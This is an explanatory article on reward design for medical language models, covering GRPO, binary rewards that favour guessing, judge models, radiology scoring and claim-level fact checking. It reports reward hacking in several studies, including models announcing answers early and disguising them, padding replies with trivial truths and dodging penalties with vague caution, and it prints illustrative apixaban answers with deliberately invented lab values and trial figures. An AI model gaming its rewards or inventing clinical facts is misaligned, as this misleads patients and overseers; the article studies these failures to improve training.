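# Reward Signals for Clinical Accuracy and Honest Uncertainty in Medical Language Models

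## How rewards train a medical language model

Medical language models answer health questions in ordinary prose, for patients or for clinicians. Developers train them partly by reward. The model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The resulting model depends largely on the scoring rule, which may count only whether the final answer is right, or may also lower the score for invented facts or raise it for pointing out that the question lacks information.

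### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the tokens that came next get higher probabilities. As *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains, such a model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts, so a fluent and confident answer can still be wrong.

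Cleaner training text would not fully fix this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that pre-training produces some false statements even when every document is accurate. A model can learn grammar from patterns that recur throughout the text, but there is no pattern from which to infer a stranger's birthday. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A dosing exception that few documents mention is probably more like a birthday than a grammar rule.

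The simplest way to turn such a model into one that answers questions is to fine-tune it on examples. People collect questions with good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers word by word. The model trains only on these good answers and writes none of its own, so if it tends to make up laboratory values, training does not directly correct that tendency.

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from what the model itself writes. It produces answers, each answer receives a number, and training makes the better-scored answers likelier and the worse-scored ones less so. That number is the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts both approaches on one scale: fine-tuning gives every example answer a weight of 1, while RL gives each of the model's answers a weight that depends on its reward and can be negative. (Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers with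 one marked as better, usually takes its answers from an earlier copy of the model.)

*DeepSeekMath* describes a fairly direct test of whether it matters that a model trains on its own fresh answers. The researchers trained a small model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. In one run, all the solutions came from the starting model. In the other, they came from the current version of the model as it trained. The two runs performed about equally at first, but the one with fresh solutions pulled clearly ahead later, once the model had diverged from the starting model.

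The Chinese company DeepSeek then left out the example stage, hypothesizing that human reasoning patterns might limit what a model would try. It rewarded only correct final answers and a prescribed format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Medical developers have adapted the method. For example, *CURE-Med* (2026) uses exact matching for closed questions and a graded score for open ones.

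### One training step in numbers

The RL method in these DeepSeek papers is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, about as large as the one being trained, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares the reward for each answer with the rewards for other answers to the same question.

A step begins with one question, to which the model writes a group of answers. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A verifier (the program, model or person that decides whether an answer is satisfactory) then gives each one a reward. In the simplest case this is a binary reward: 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, meaning the answer that the developers take as right, and 0 for anything else. Each reward then becomes an advantage:

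$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean.

If four answers have rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, and the spread is also 0.5 because every reward lies that far from the mean. The advantages are (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 for the two right answers and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1 for the two wrong ones. Training raises the probability of every word in the right answers and lowers it for every word in the wrong ones. Two limits keep the step small: a cap on how much one update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Groups are larger in practice. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question in the mathematics work and 16 in the later reasoning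 model.

The exact figures depend on convention, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Some programs compute the spread by dividing by one less than the group size, which turns the ±1 above into about ±0.87. Most also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean falls to 0.25 and the spread to about 0.43. The one right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success moves the model more than a common one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a variant that does not divide by the spread, because dividing favors questions whose answers nearly all score alike. The drawback is a weaker signal from hard questions where only one attempt in many succeeds.

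If all four answers to a question are wrong, the model learns nothing from their rewards, because every reward equals the mean of 0 and so every advantage is 0. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) writes out the algebra, which also gives advantages of 0 when all four answers are right. In both cases, only the pull toward the reference copy remains, if developers use one. *DAPO* (2025) samples extra questions and throws out those on which the answers are all right or all wrong. This saves computing time but doesn't help with a medical question that the model always gets wrong. GRPO lowers the probability of a bad answer only when there is a better one in the same group, so it doesn't discourage the model from giving four confident, dangerous answers.

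When the reward comes at the end of an answer, every word in that answer receives the same advantage. If the final dose is right, training reinforces all the text that led to it, including any facts the model made up.

### Why a binary reward favors guessing

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of being right if it answers. Under a binary reward its expected reward is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p.$$

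Abstaining, or declining to answer, earns 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" whenever the probability $p$ of being correct is above zero. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 on average.

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. Their formal argument shows that the best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Some response must be right, and there are finitely many possible responses, so at least one has a nonzero chance of being right, while every abstention scores zero.

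Kalai, Nachum and colleagues were writing about tests and how developers use test scores to choose between models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave a little. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, but it still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

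*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) applies the same point to training. A binary reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer, and an abstention the same score as an error. In GRPO, an abstention's reward is 0 and the group's mean reward can't be lower than 0, so the abstention's advantage is never positive. In a group made up of one lucky guess, two wrong answers and one "I don't know", the guess gets an advantage of +1.73 and the "I don't know" gets −0.58, the same as the wrong answers.

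Experiments support this, though mostly outside medicine. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with an instruction in every prompt to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, many of them ordinary problems with a key fact deleted. After training, the models declined to answer 0% to 16% of the time, depending on the model and the question set, and in some cases the rate had dropped by more than 80%. The training used PPO, but the incentive is the same. The training problems were all answerable, so declining was never the right response, which may explain part of the drop.

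Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same pattern on logic puzzles. With no penalty for errors, a small model almost never abstained and still got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. They also tested eleven leading models of the time on question sets that included MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and stated a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer in the prompt. Abstention stayed near zero. They argue that prompts can't undo what training has rewarded, which is plausible, but an experiment on finished models doesn't isolate training as the cause. However, Kalai and colleagues found that four newer models did abstain more as the stated penalty rose. These models still abstained too little, because at the higher penalties each would have scored better by never answering.

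### An 82-year-old asks about apixaban

An 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation asks a medical model what dose of apixaban to take. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Apixaban, sold as Eliquis, is an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood clot less readily. It lowers the risk of stroke but can cause serious, even fatal, bleeding.

The drug's US label (FDA, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*) sets the dose for most such patients at 5 mg twice daily. It lowers the dose to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. The question gives only the patient's age, which meets one condition. Either dose could be right, depending on the patient's weight and serum creatinine.

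Prescribers get this rule wrong too. The Korean study *Clinical characteristics of apixaban prescription in AF patients with single dose-reduction criterion* included 593 patients who met only the age criterion. The label dose for them is 5 mg, yet 58.3% were on the reduced dose. *Apixaban Dose in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation and Acute Coronary Syndrome* describes a trial population in which only 90 of the 229 patients on the reduced dose met the criteria for it.

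Here are four answers that a model might write:

- The bare dose: "Take 5 mg twice daily."
- The invented creatinine: "Your creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL, so you don't need the lower dose. Take 5 mg twice daily."
- The invented trial figure: "Take 5 mg twice daily. In the ARISTOTLE trial this dose prevented 62% of strokes in people over 80."
- The question back: "The usual dose is 5 mg twice daily, but it is 2.5 mg if two of these apply: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. You meet the first. What do you weigh, and what was your last creatinine? Please confirm the dose with your prescriber."

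The patient never mentioned a creatinine value. Even if it were 1.1, a weight of 60 kg or less would still call for a lower dose. ARISTOTLE is a real trial that compared apixaban with warfarin, an older anticoagulant, but the 62% figure is made up. According to PrescriberPoint's *Apixaban Prescribing Information*, the trial gave 2.5 mg to patients who met two of the three conditions, so it doesn't support giving 5 mg regardless of weight and kidney function.

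The binary reward for each of these answers depends on the reference answer. The table gives each reward, with the answer's GRPO advantage in brackets, for a verifier that checks for a single final recommendation.

| Answer | Reference: 5 mg | Reference: 2.5 mg | Reference: depends on weight and creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare dose | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Invented creatinine | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |
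| Invented trial figure | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Question back | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (0) | 1 (+1.73) |

If the developers recorded the usual dose, training strongly discourages the only answer that fits the label and the facts, and discourages no other. If they recorded 2.5 mg, the model learns nothing. The reward favors asking only if somebody noticed in advance that the question can't be settled. With any of the three references, a binary reward scores the bare dose the same as the two answers with invented content, because they all end in the same dose and the verifier checks only the dose.

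### What a reward could target instead

Correctness is the obvious thing to reward, but scoring it takes care for this patient because the correct response is a dosing rule and a request for two facts. A response that gives a single dose instead can match the reference by luck.

Another target is the absence of fabrication. Fabrication is false or unsupported clinical content presented as fact. A false claim, such as the 62%, contradicts medical fact or the facts about the patient. An unsupported claim is one that the cited sources or the patient's record do not bear out. The creatinine of 1.1 is unsupported even if a later blood test happens to confirm it. The bare dose is also unsupported, strictly speaking, because nothing in the question establishes that 5 mg is right for this person, though it comes with no invented evidence.

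A model could easily satisfy a reward that only punished fabrication by writing very little, which is one reason to reward completeness as well. Even the answer that replies with a question is incomplete here, because it doesn't ask about other medicines. The label halves the 5 mg dose for patients who take certain other drugs, including the antifungal ketoconazole.

For the apixaban question, honest uncertainty means naming the missing facts and asking for them. For other questions, it may mean declining to answer, or giving an answer with a probability that matches how often such answers are right, which is called calibration.

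Each target needs a verifier that can detect when an answer meets it, and such a verifier is harder to build in medicine than in mathematics. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) points out that a nearly correct clinical answer can differ from the correct one by a single substituted term, and that no program can run the answer to check whether it is right.

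## Scoring an answer against a reference answer

The easiest medical verifier to build compares the model's answer with a reference answer and measures clinical correctness as agreement between the two. Developers have to choose how strict the comparison should be. The strictest accepts only the letter of the correct option, looser ones accept any wording with the same meaning, and the loosest give partial credit for close answers.

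### Exact match on exam questions

Multiple-choice exams come with an answer key, so scoring a model's answers takes no medical judgment. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small general model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,178 questions from MedQA. The reward was 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for breaking the required format, which put the reasoning in one marked section and the letter in another.

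Although the training data contained no examples of medical reasoning, the model was about as accurate on MedQA as a copy fine-tuned on the same questions and answer letters, and about 8 points more accurate on health questions from a different benchmark. Some of that 8-point lead may come simply from reasoning before answering, since the fine-tuned copy had learned to give the letter straight away.

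Partway through training, the model began to open its reasoning section with the answer and justify it afterwards. This is a form of reward hacking, raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues tried to penalize the early answers, but the model began phrasing them in other ways. They also tried a penalty for wrong answer letters, which slightly lowered accuracy and made early answers more common.

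### A second model as judge

Patients don't supply answer options, so a model has to answer in its own words. Exact match then fails on synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) presented an early solution in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*. They started with 192,000 multiple-choice exam questions and dropped those that three small models all got right, along with any that might have more than one correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote the remaining 40,000 as open questions, each with a short reference answer. During training, GPT-4o also judged whether the model's answer agreed with the reference.

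The researchers checked samples of these judgments by hand. GPT-4o was right 96.5% of the time in the first stage of training and 94.5% in the second. A program that searched for the reference wording was right only 70.5% and 74.5% of the time.

The first stage fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on worked reasoning. The second used RL, with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for a response that skipped the reasoning. RL raised accuracy on MedQA from 69.0% to 72.6%, and the average over seven test sets from 59.8% to 63.9%. The judge is 94.5% accurate, so about one judgment in 18 is wrong. If it tends to accept a certain kind of vague answer, training will make that kind more common. An "I don't know" in the required form would presumably count as wrong and receive 0.1, the same as a confident error.

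*CURE-Med* uses GPT-4.1 to score each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it agrees with the reference, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The reward also includes a point for answering in the question's language and another for using the required format, each with its own weight. The data are 15,774 questions in 13 languages, drawn from MedlinePlus, a US government health site. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked examples raised its accuracy from 29.6% to 50.0%, and RL then raised it to 54.4%, so the reward accounts for about 4 of the 25 points gained.

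Partial credit can help where a binary reward gives no signal. If all four answers in a GRPO group are wrong but one is closer to the reference answer, the rewards differ and the model can learn from them. But GRPO magnifies small differences, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the extra 0.02 is noise in the judge's scoring, the model learns from it as strongly as it would from one correct answer among three wrong ones.

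*ControlMed* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) turns a graded judgment back into a binary reward. A judge model estimates the probability that an answer agrees with the reference, and the reward is 1 if that probability exceeds 0.4 and the format is valid. This threshold is lenient, since a validly formatted answer can earn full reward even if the judge's estimate makes it more likely wrong than right. Before RL, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 1.4 million synthetic medical examples. After RL, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% on MedQA but fell from 62.8% to 62.2% on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions. Each figure comes from a single test run, so changes this small could be chance.

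Other developers add up several imperfect measures in a composite reward. MBZUAI's *How reinforcement learning can help medical AI systems reason like a doctor* (2026) describes MediX-R1, a family of models for medical images and text from that Abu Dhabi university. Its reward has four parts:

- a language model's verdict on whether the answer agrees with the reference
- the similarity of the two texts after a program has turned each into a list of numbers (an embedding)
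- a check that the reasoning and the conclusion are in separate sections
- a check that the model has named the type of image, such as CT or MRI, before it starts to reason

When the reward used only one of its first two parts, the models learned to raise it without giving useful answers. Embedding similarity is a weak check by itself, because two sentences can score as nearly identical even when one says "left" and the other says "right". The developers trained vision-language models of three sizes on 51,000 examples. The largest averaged 73.6% over 17 test sets, the highest of any model they tested.

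Liu, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling is Not All You Need*, did the opposite, rewarding only the final answer and the format to avoid reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B on public exam questions and on synthetic ones built from Wikipedia, and the larger model came close to GPT-4o on a hard medical benchmark. The two experiences may be compatible, because a program that compares the final answer with the key is hard to exploit unless the key is wrong, whereas wording can affect a judge model's verdict or a similarity score.

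### Scoring a radiology report

A chest X-ray report lists findings rather than giving a single final answer, so developers compare its findings with those in a radiologist's report on the same image. A labeling program called CheXpert reads each report and marks which of 14 items the report mentions as present, such as pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) or pleural effusion (fluid in the same space). CheXbert does the same with a trained language model instead of hand-written rules.

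A finding in both reports is a true positive (TP), one only in the model's report is a false positive (FP), and one only in the radiologist's report is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of the model's findings that the radiologist also reported, and recall is the share of the radiologist's findings that the model reported. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

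Suppose the radiologist reports a pneumothorax, a pleural effusion, an enlarged heart and atelectasis (here, a small area of collapsed lung). The table gives the F1 and severity-weighted F1 scores for three drafts. The weights, invented for illustration, are 5 for the pneumothorax, 3 for pneumonia, 2 each for the effusion and the enlarged heart, and 1 for the atelectasis.

| Draft report | TP | FP | FN | F1 | Weighted F1 |
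|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the pneumothorax | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Misses the atelectasis | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Finds all four and adds a pneumonia | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Plain F1 gives the same score for omitting a large pneumothorax, which can kill within hours, as for omitting a small atelectasis, which often needs no treatment. Training on plain F1 would therefore discourage both omissions equally, whereas the weighted version gives them different scores.

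F1 can also encourage guessing. Suppose a poor draft has one correct finding, two false ones and two omissions, and the model is unsure about one more finding. If the model includes it, F1 is 0.50 when the finding is real and 0.29 when it isn't. If the model leaves it out, F1 is 0.29 when the finding is real and 0.33 when it isn't. Including it gives the higher expected score whenever the finding has more than about an 18% chance of being real, so the reward can favor reporting a finding that is probably absent.

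*Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (Zhao, Xia and Li, 2026) used a reward that combined label F1 with a GPT-3.5 score for how closely the generated report matched the radiologist's in meaning and writing style. The system started from a pretrained LLaVA-type vision-language model, took retrieved medical facts as extra input, and was trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. Its F1 was 0.415, against 0.371 for an earlier system. It missed fewer findings (recall was 0.436 against 0.348), but a larger share of the findings it reported were absent from the radiologist's report (precision was 0.394 against 0.458). That fits the incentive in F1, though the two systems differ in much more than their rewards.

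Labels also omit a finding's location and size. RadGraph is a more detailed scheme in which a program extracts findings, body parts and the links between them. It would record "small left pneumothorax" as a pneumothorax that is present, small and on the left. The RadGraph score measures how many of these items and links the two reports share, so placing a pneumothorax on the wrong side lowers the score.

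GREEN uses a language model to read both reports and count the matched findings and the clinically significant errors. The errors include invented findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severity. The score, which can also serve as a target for confidence training, is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}.$$

The draft without the pneumothorax gets 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The draft without the atelectasis gets 3/3 = 1 if the language model classifies that omission as insignificant. GREEN therefore distinguishes errors by severity only roughly, because every error above the threshold counts equally, whether it is a missed pneumothorax or a moderately misjudged effusion.

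### A right answer from wrong reasoning

An answer can match the reference even when its reasoning is unsound. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the fifth step of the reasoning contains a made-up blood test result for AFP, a protein that some tumors release. Steps 8 and 9 rely on that result, but the final diagnosis, immature teratoma, is still correct. A verifier that checks only the diagnosis gives this answer full reward.

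The researchers planted that error to test verifiers. In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured reasoning errors during actual training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MedQA using GRPO, with a reward for the right letter and the right format. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 50.4%, but the average number of fabricated or unsupported claims in an answer's reasoning also rose, from 0.69 to 1.21. Language models counted these claims, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the reasoning clearly didn't improve along with accuracy.

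### Scoring each step

A process reward scores the steps of the reasoning as well as, or instead of, the final answer. The main difficulty is getting labels for the steps, because paying physicians to mark each one is expensive. A common automatic method has a model continue from a given step several times and labels the step good if the continuations reach the right answer. On hard questions, this method marks valid early steps as bad because the model goes wrong later. It could also pass the invented AFP result, because that result leads to the right diagnosis.

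Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, instead checked the steps against medical sources. For each exam question, they sampled 16 chains of reasoning from a model and used the question and the reasoning to search for relevant guidelines and literature. A large language model read these documents, the question and the reference answer, and marked each step + or −. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the marks from the documents, the question and the reasoning, without the reference answer. The questions came from the MedQA training set (10,178 questions) and three other sets (500 questions each).

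The trained scorer gives each step a probability of being correct, and the score for the whole chain is the lowest of these. Suppose an answer to the apixaban question has three steps:

1. The patient is 82, which meets the age condition: 0.95.
2. The creatinine is 1.1, so the second condition isn't met: 0.10.
3. The dose is therefore 5 mg twice daily: 0.90.

The chain scores 0.10. An average would give 0.65 and partly hide the invented creatinine. These scores are made up, but the scorer has the information to catch the error because its input includes the question, which contains no creatinine value.

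Yun and colleagues used the scorer to choose among up to 64 attempts at each question. The untrained Llama model got 70.9% of MedQA right. Choosing the attempt with the highest score raised this to 76.8%, and choosing the final answer with the highest total score across all attempts raised it to 79.2%. Part of this gain comes from having many attempts to choose from. An earlier medical scorer with labels from the continuation method reached 75.6% when scores were totaled the same way, so checking against documents may add 3 or 4 points. They also used the scorer to filter fine-tuning examples, but not as an RL reward. RL strongly reinforces any steps that the scorer wrongly accepts, and choosing among finished answers doesn't test for that.

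Zheng and colleagues measured how many bad steps such scorers miss. Language models inserted 14 types of error into correct chains of reasoning, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. Of the 20 general models prompted to mark the steps, GPT-5.4 did best, with 75.4% on the average of F1 for bad steps and F1 for good steps. A Qwen3-8B model trained on similar chains reached 86.6%, but it still missed nearly half of the cases where the reasoning skipped a necessary step and about a third of those where it left out a safety check. If this model supplied the reward, a chain that never checks for a drug allergy would often score well.

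In a few medical tasks, a program can check the model's steps against fixed rules. *Beyond Outcome Verification* applies process rewards to risk-of-bias assessment, where a reviewer judges whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its result. Guidelines lay out the criteria and the path from each decision to the next, so a program can verify that the model followed them. This reward produced an F1 6.5% higher than a reward for the final label alone. Most bedside decisions lack such complete rules.

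### Keeping the reasoning in its place

A cheaper approach leaves the content of the reasoning alone and penalizes the model for skipping or misplacing it. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, designed a reward against the shortcuts that appeared in *Med-RLVR*:

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

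$R_{\text{binary}}$ is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 when both the answer and the format are wrong. $P_{\text{answer}}$ measures how closely the reasoning section resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and applies only above a set threshold. $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning section begins. If the answer is right but the reasoning section has a resemblance of 0.8, the reward is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. That is still well above the 0 for a carefully reasoned wrong answer, so the penalty reduces the incentive to use stock phrases in place of reasoning but doesn't remove it.

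They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 MedQA questions and tested them on 200. Qwen2.5 trained with the new reward had one of these violations in 5% of its answers and was 40% accurate, compared with 23% and 34% for the comparison model without it. For Llama 3.2, violations fell from 11% to 6% on MedQA but rose from 32% to 36% on health questions from another benchmark, where accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. The test for violations used the same two measures as the penalties, so a model that learned to disguise an early answer would appear to have improved.

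Gu and colleagues propose replacing the plain reward with one that gives 10 points for the right letter and up to 2 for the form of the reasoning. A response earns one of those 2 points for having a separate conclusion and a diagnostic section split into a first impression and an analysis. It earns another half point if the conclusion refers back to the diagnostic section, and up to half a point for staying on topic and in one language.

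Without prior fine-tuning, this reward lowered the number of fabricated or unsupported claims on MedQA from 1.21 to 1.06 per answer. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the count was 0.81 with the plain reward and 0.76 with the new one, so most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning. The final model still made slightly more such claims than the original model, which averaged 0.69, but its reasoning also contained about twice as many accurate, relevant facts. The reward never checks whether a statement in the diagnostic section is true, so a conclusion can earn the extra half point by citing a creatinine value that the model invented earlier.

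### The rest of a long reply

A patient who asks about apixaban may get a 300-word reply, while the reference answer covers only the dose. The score then doesn't depend on whether the reply includes a bleeding warning, a question about ketoconazole or a correct explanation of the dosing rule.

A longer reference answer solves only part of this problem. In radiology, the reference is a whole report, but a model still loses points for reporting a real finding that the radiologist left out, and label F1 doesn't penalize false statements about anything outside its 14 labels.

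Requiring a single reference answer also affects which questions reach the training set. Chen and colleagues removed questions that might have more than one correct answer, and *CURE-Med* discarded those that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information. The apixaban question would fail both filters, and a model trained on the remaining questions gets no practice noticing that a fact is missing.

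## Penalizing false medical claims

Developers can score a long reply by having a verifier check each claim and reducing the reward for every false one it finds.

### Splitting a reply into claims

A program splits the reply into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information and make sense on their own. A verifier checks each claim, and the score is the share that passes. For example, the apixaban reply with the invented trial figure splits roughly into these claims:

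- The usual apixaban dose in atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice daily.
- The ARISTOTLE trial tested apixaban at 5 mg twice daily.
- In that trial, apixaban prevented 62% of strokes in people over 80.

Only the claim about strokes is false, so the reply scores two thirds, whereas a binary reward on the dose ignored the error.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed this kind of score on biographies. They asked language models to write about 183 people and paid freelancers to check every claim against Wikipedia. For a text $y$ with a set of claims $A_y$, the score is

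$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A_y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of claims in } A_y}.$$

ChatGPT scored 58%. About 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so judging whole sentences would have been too coarse. Checking cost about $4 per biography. The researchers also built an automatic version whose estimates came within 2% of the human scores.

The formula gives every claim equal weight. That may be acceptable for biographies, but in medicine a wrong dose matters far more than a wrong approval date. The score also does not account for omissions, and the average excludes questions the model declined to answer.

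Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used the share of true claims in an answer as a training signal. They wrote six questions about each of 200 medical conditions, sampled six answers to each question and checked the claims against Wikipedia. In every pair of answers, they marked the one with the larger share of true claims as better, and they trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization. On held-out conditions, this cut a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model's wrong facts per answer from 6.75 to 3.47 and raised its correct facts from 11.75 to 12.53.

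Another version didn't use Wikipedia. A program turned each claim into a question, a model answered it 20 times, and the share of answers that matched the most common one served as an estimate of how likely the claim was to be true. This version reduced the number of wrong facts less, to 4.80. It can't catch an error that the model makes consistently.

### The fact verifier in Baichuan-M3

Tian and colleagues scored a fixed set of answers once. RL requires scoring every new answer during training, which is much more work. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan. The model's predecessor, Baichuan-M2, was trained mainly with a reward for meeting a list of medical criteria. Once it met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to gain the remaining points, and these details raised the risk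 of errors.

The system begins with a claim extractor, which breaks compound sentences into single facts, replaces pronouns with what they refer to, and removes repeated claims and fragments that state no checkable fact. When the model discusses a multiple-choice question, the extractor skips the wrong options that the model merely recites, since these would otherwise look like false claims.

GPT-5 extracted claims well but too slowly for RL, so the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The smaller model finds 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 finds, compared with 30.5% for a similar model without that training. More than a quarter of the claims that GPT-5 would have extracted therefore never reach the verifier, and the model undergoing RL receives no penalty for any that are false.

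The verifier is a language model with a search tool. It searches medical sources such as clinical guidelines, decides after each search whether it has enough evidence, and then labels the claim supported, refuted or uncertain. Because it runs new searches, it can account for guidelines that changed after it was trained.

One round of training can produce thousands of claims, too many to search for individually. Different answers to one question tend to make the same claims in different words, so the system stores its verdicts in a two-level cache. The first level reuses a verdict when the wording is identical. The second compares embeddings and reuses the verdict on an earlier claim if it is close enough. As the cache filled, the share of claims with a stored verdict rose from under 40% to about 80%, and outside searches fell by about 85%.

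Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the second level can treat claims with slightly different dosages as the same. For example, if the cache holds "the usual apixaban dose is 5 mg twice daily", labeled supported, a later claim that the usual dose is 50 mg twice daily could inherit that label because the wording is nearly the same. A tenfold overdose would then count as supported. They rely on a later step, which groups similar claims, to deal with such errors, but that step also compares embeddings and could make the same mistake.

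### Padding and saying very little

The simplest penalty subtracts the share of bad claims from the rest of the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{bad}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $R_{\text{task}}$ is the task score, which runs from 0 to 1. A judge model assigns this score by checking the reply against weighted criteria, some of which change during training.

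If two of the ten claims in a response are false, the share of false claims is 20%. The model can lower that share to 10% by adding ten trivial truths, such as "apixaban is a medicine" and "a stroke is serious", without removing either false claim. Dou and colleagues call this dilution. A model can also avoid the penalty by being over-cautious, because "please ask your doctor" contains no false claims.

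Padding can inflate factual precision, the share of claims that are supported. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned models to write obvious or repetitive statements about a person, and these models scored over 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge.

Padding can also appear when nobody is trying to game the reward. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general factual questions. Rewarding only precision, the share of claims that were supported, raised it from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge model preferred the new replies to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a small bonus for the number of supported claims raised precision further, to 74.5%, but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, because the model was adding true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment,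 a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

Replies didn't get shorter in these runs. One reason may be that the researchers divided the number of supported claims by the total plus one, so a reply with a single true claim scores 1/2, while a reply with twenty scores 20/21. They mostly eliminated the padding by replacing the bonus for quantity with a bonus for replies that a judge preferred to the original model's. The preference rate rose to 54.4%, and precision was still 68.1%.

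### Grouping and weighting the claims

Baichuan-M3's remedy starts by grouping claims with similar embeddings and keeping one representative from each group. Ten paraphrases of one truth then count once. Each representative claim $c_k$ gets a saliency weight, equal to its highest similarity to any sentence $s_j$ in the reply:

$$w_k = \max_j \cos(c_k, s_j)$$

The cosine measures how alike two embeddings are, with 1 for a perfect match. The factuality reward is the weighted share of bad claims, with a minus sign:

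$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $b_k$ is 1 if the verifier labeled the claim refuted or uncertain, and 0 if it labeled the claim supported. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

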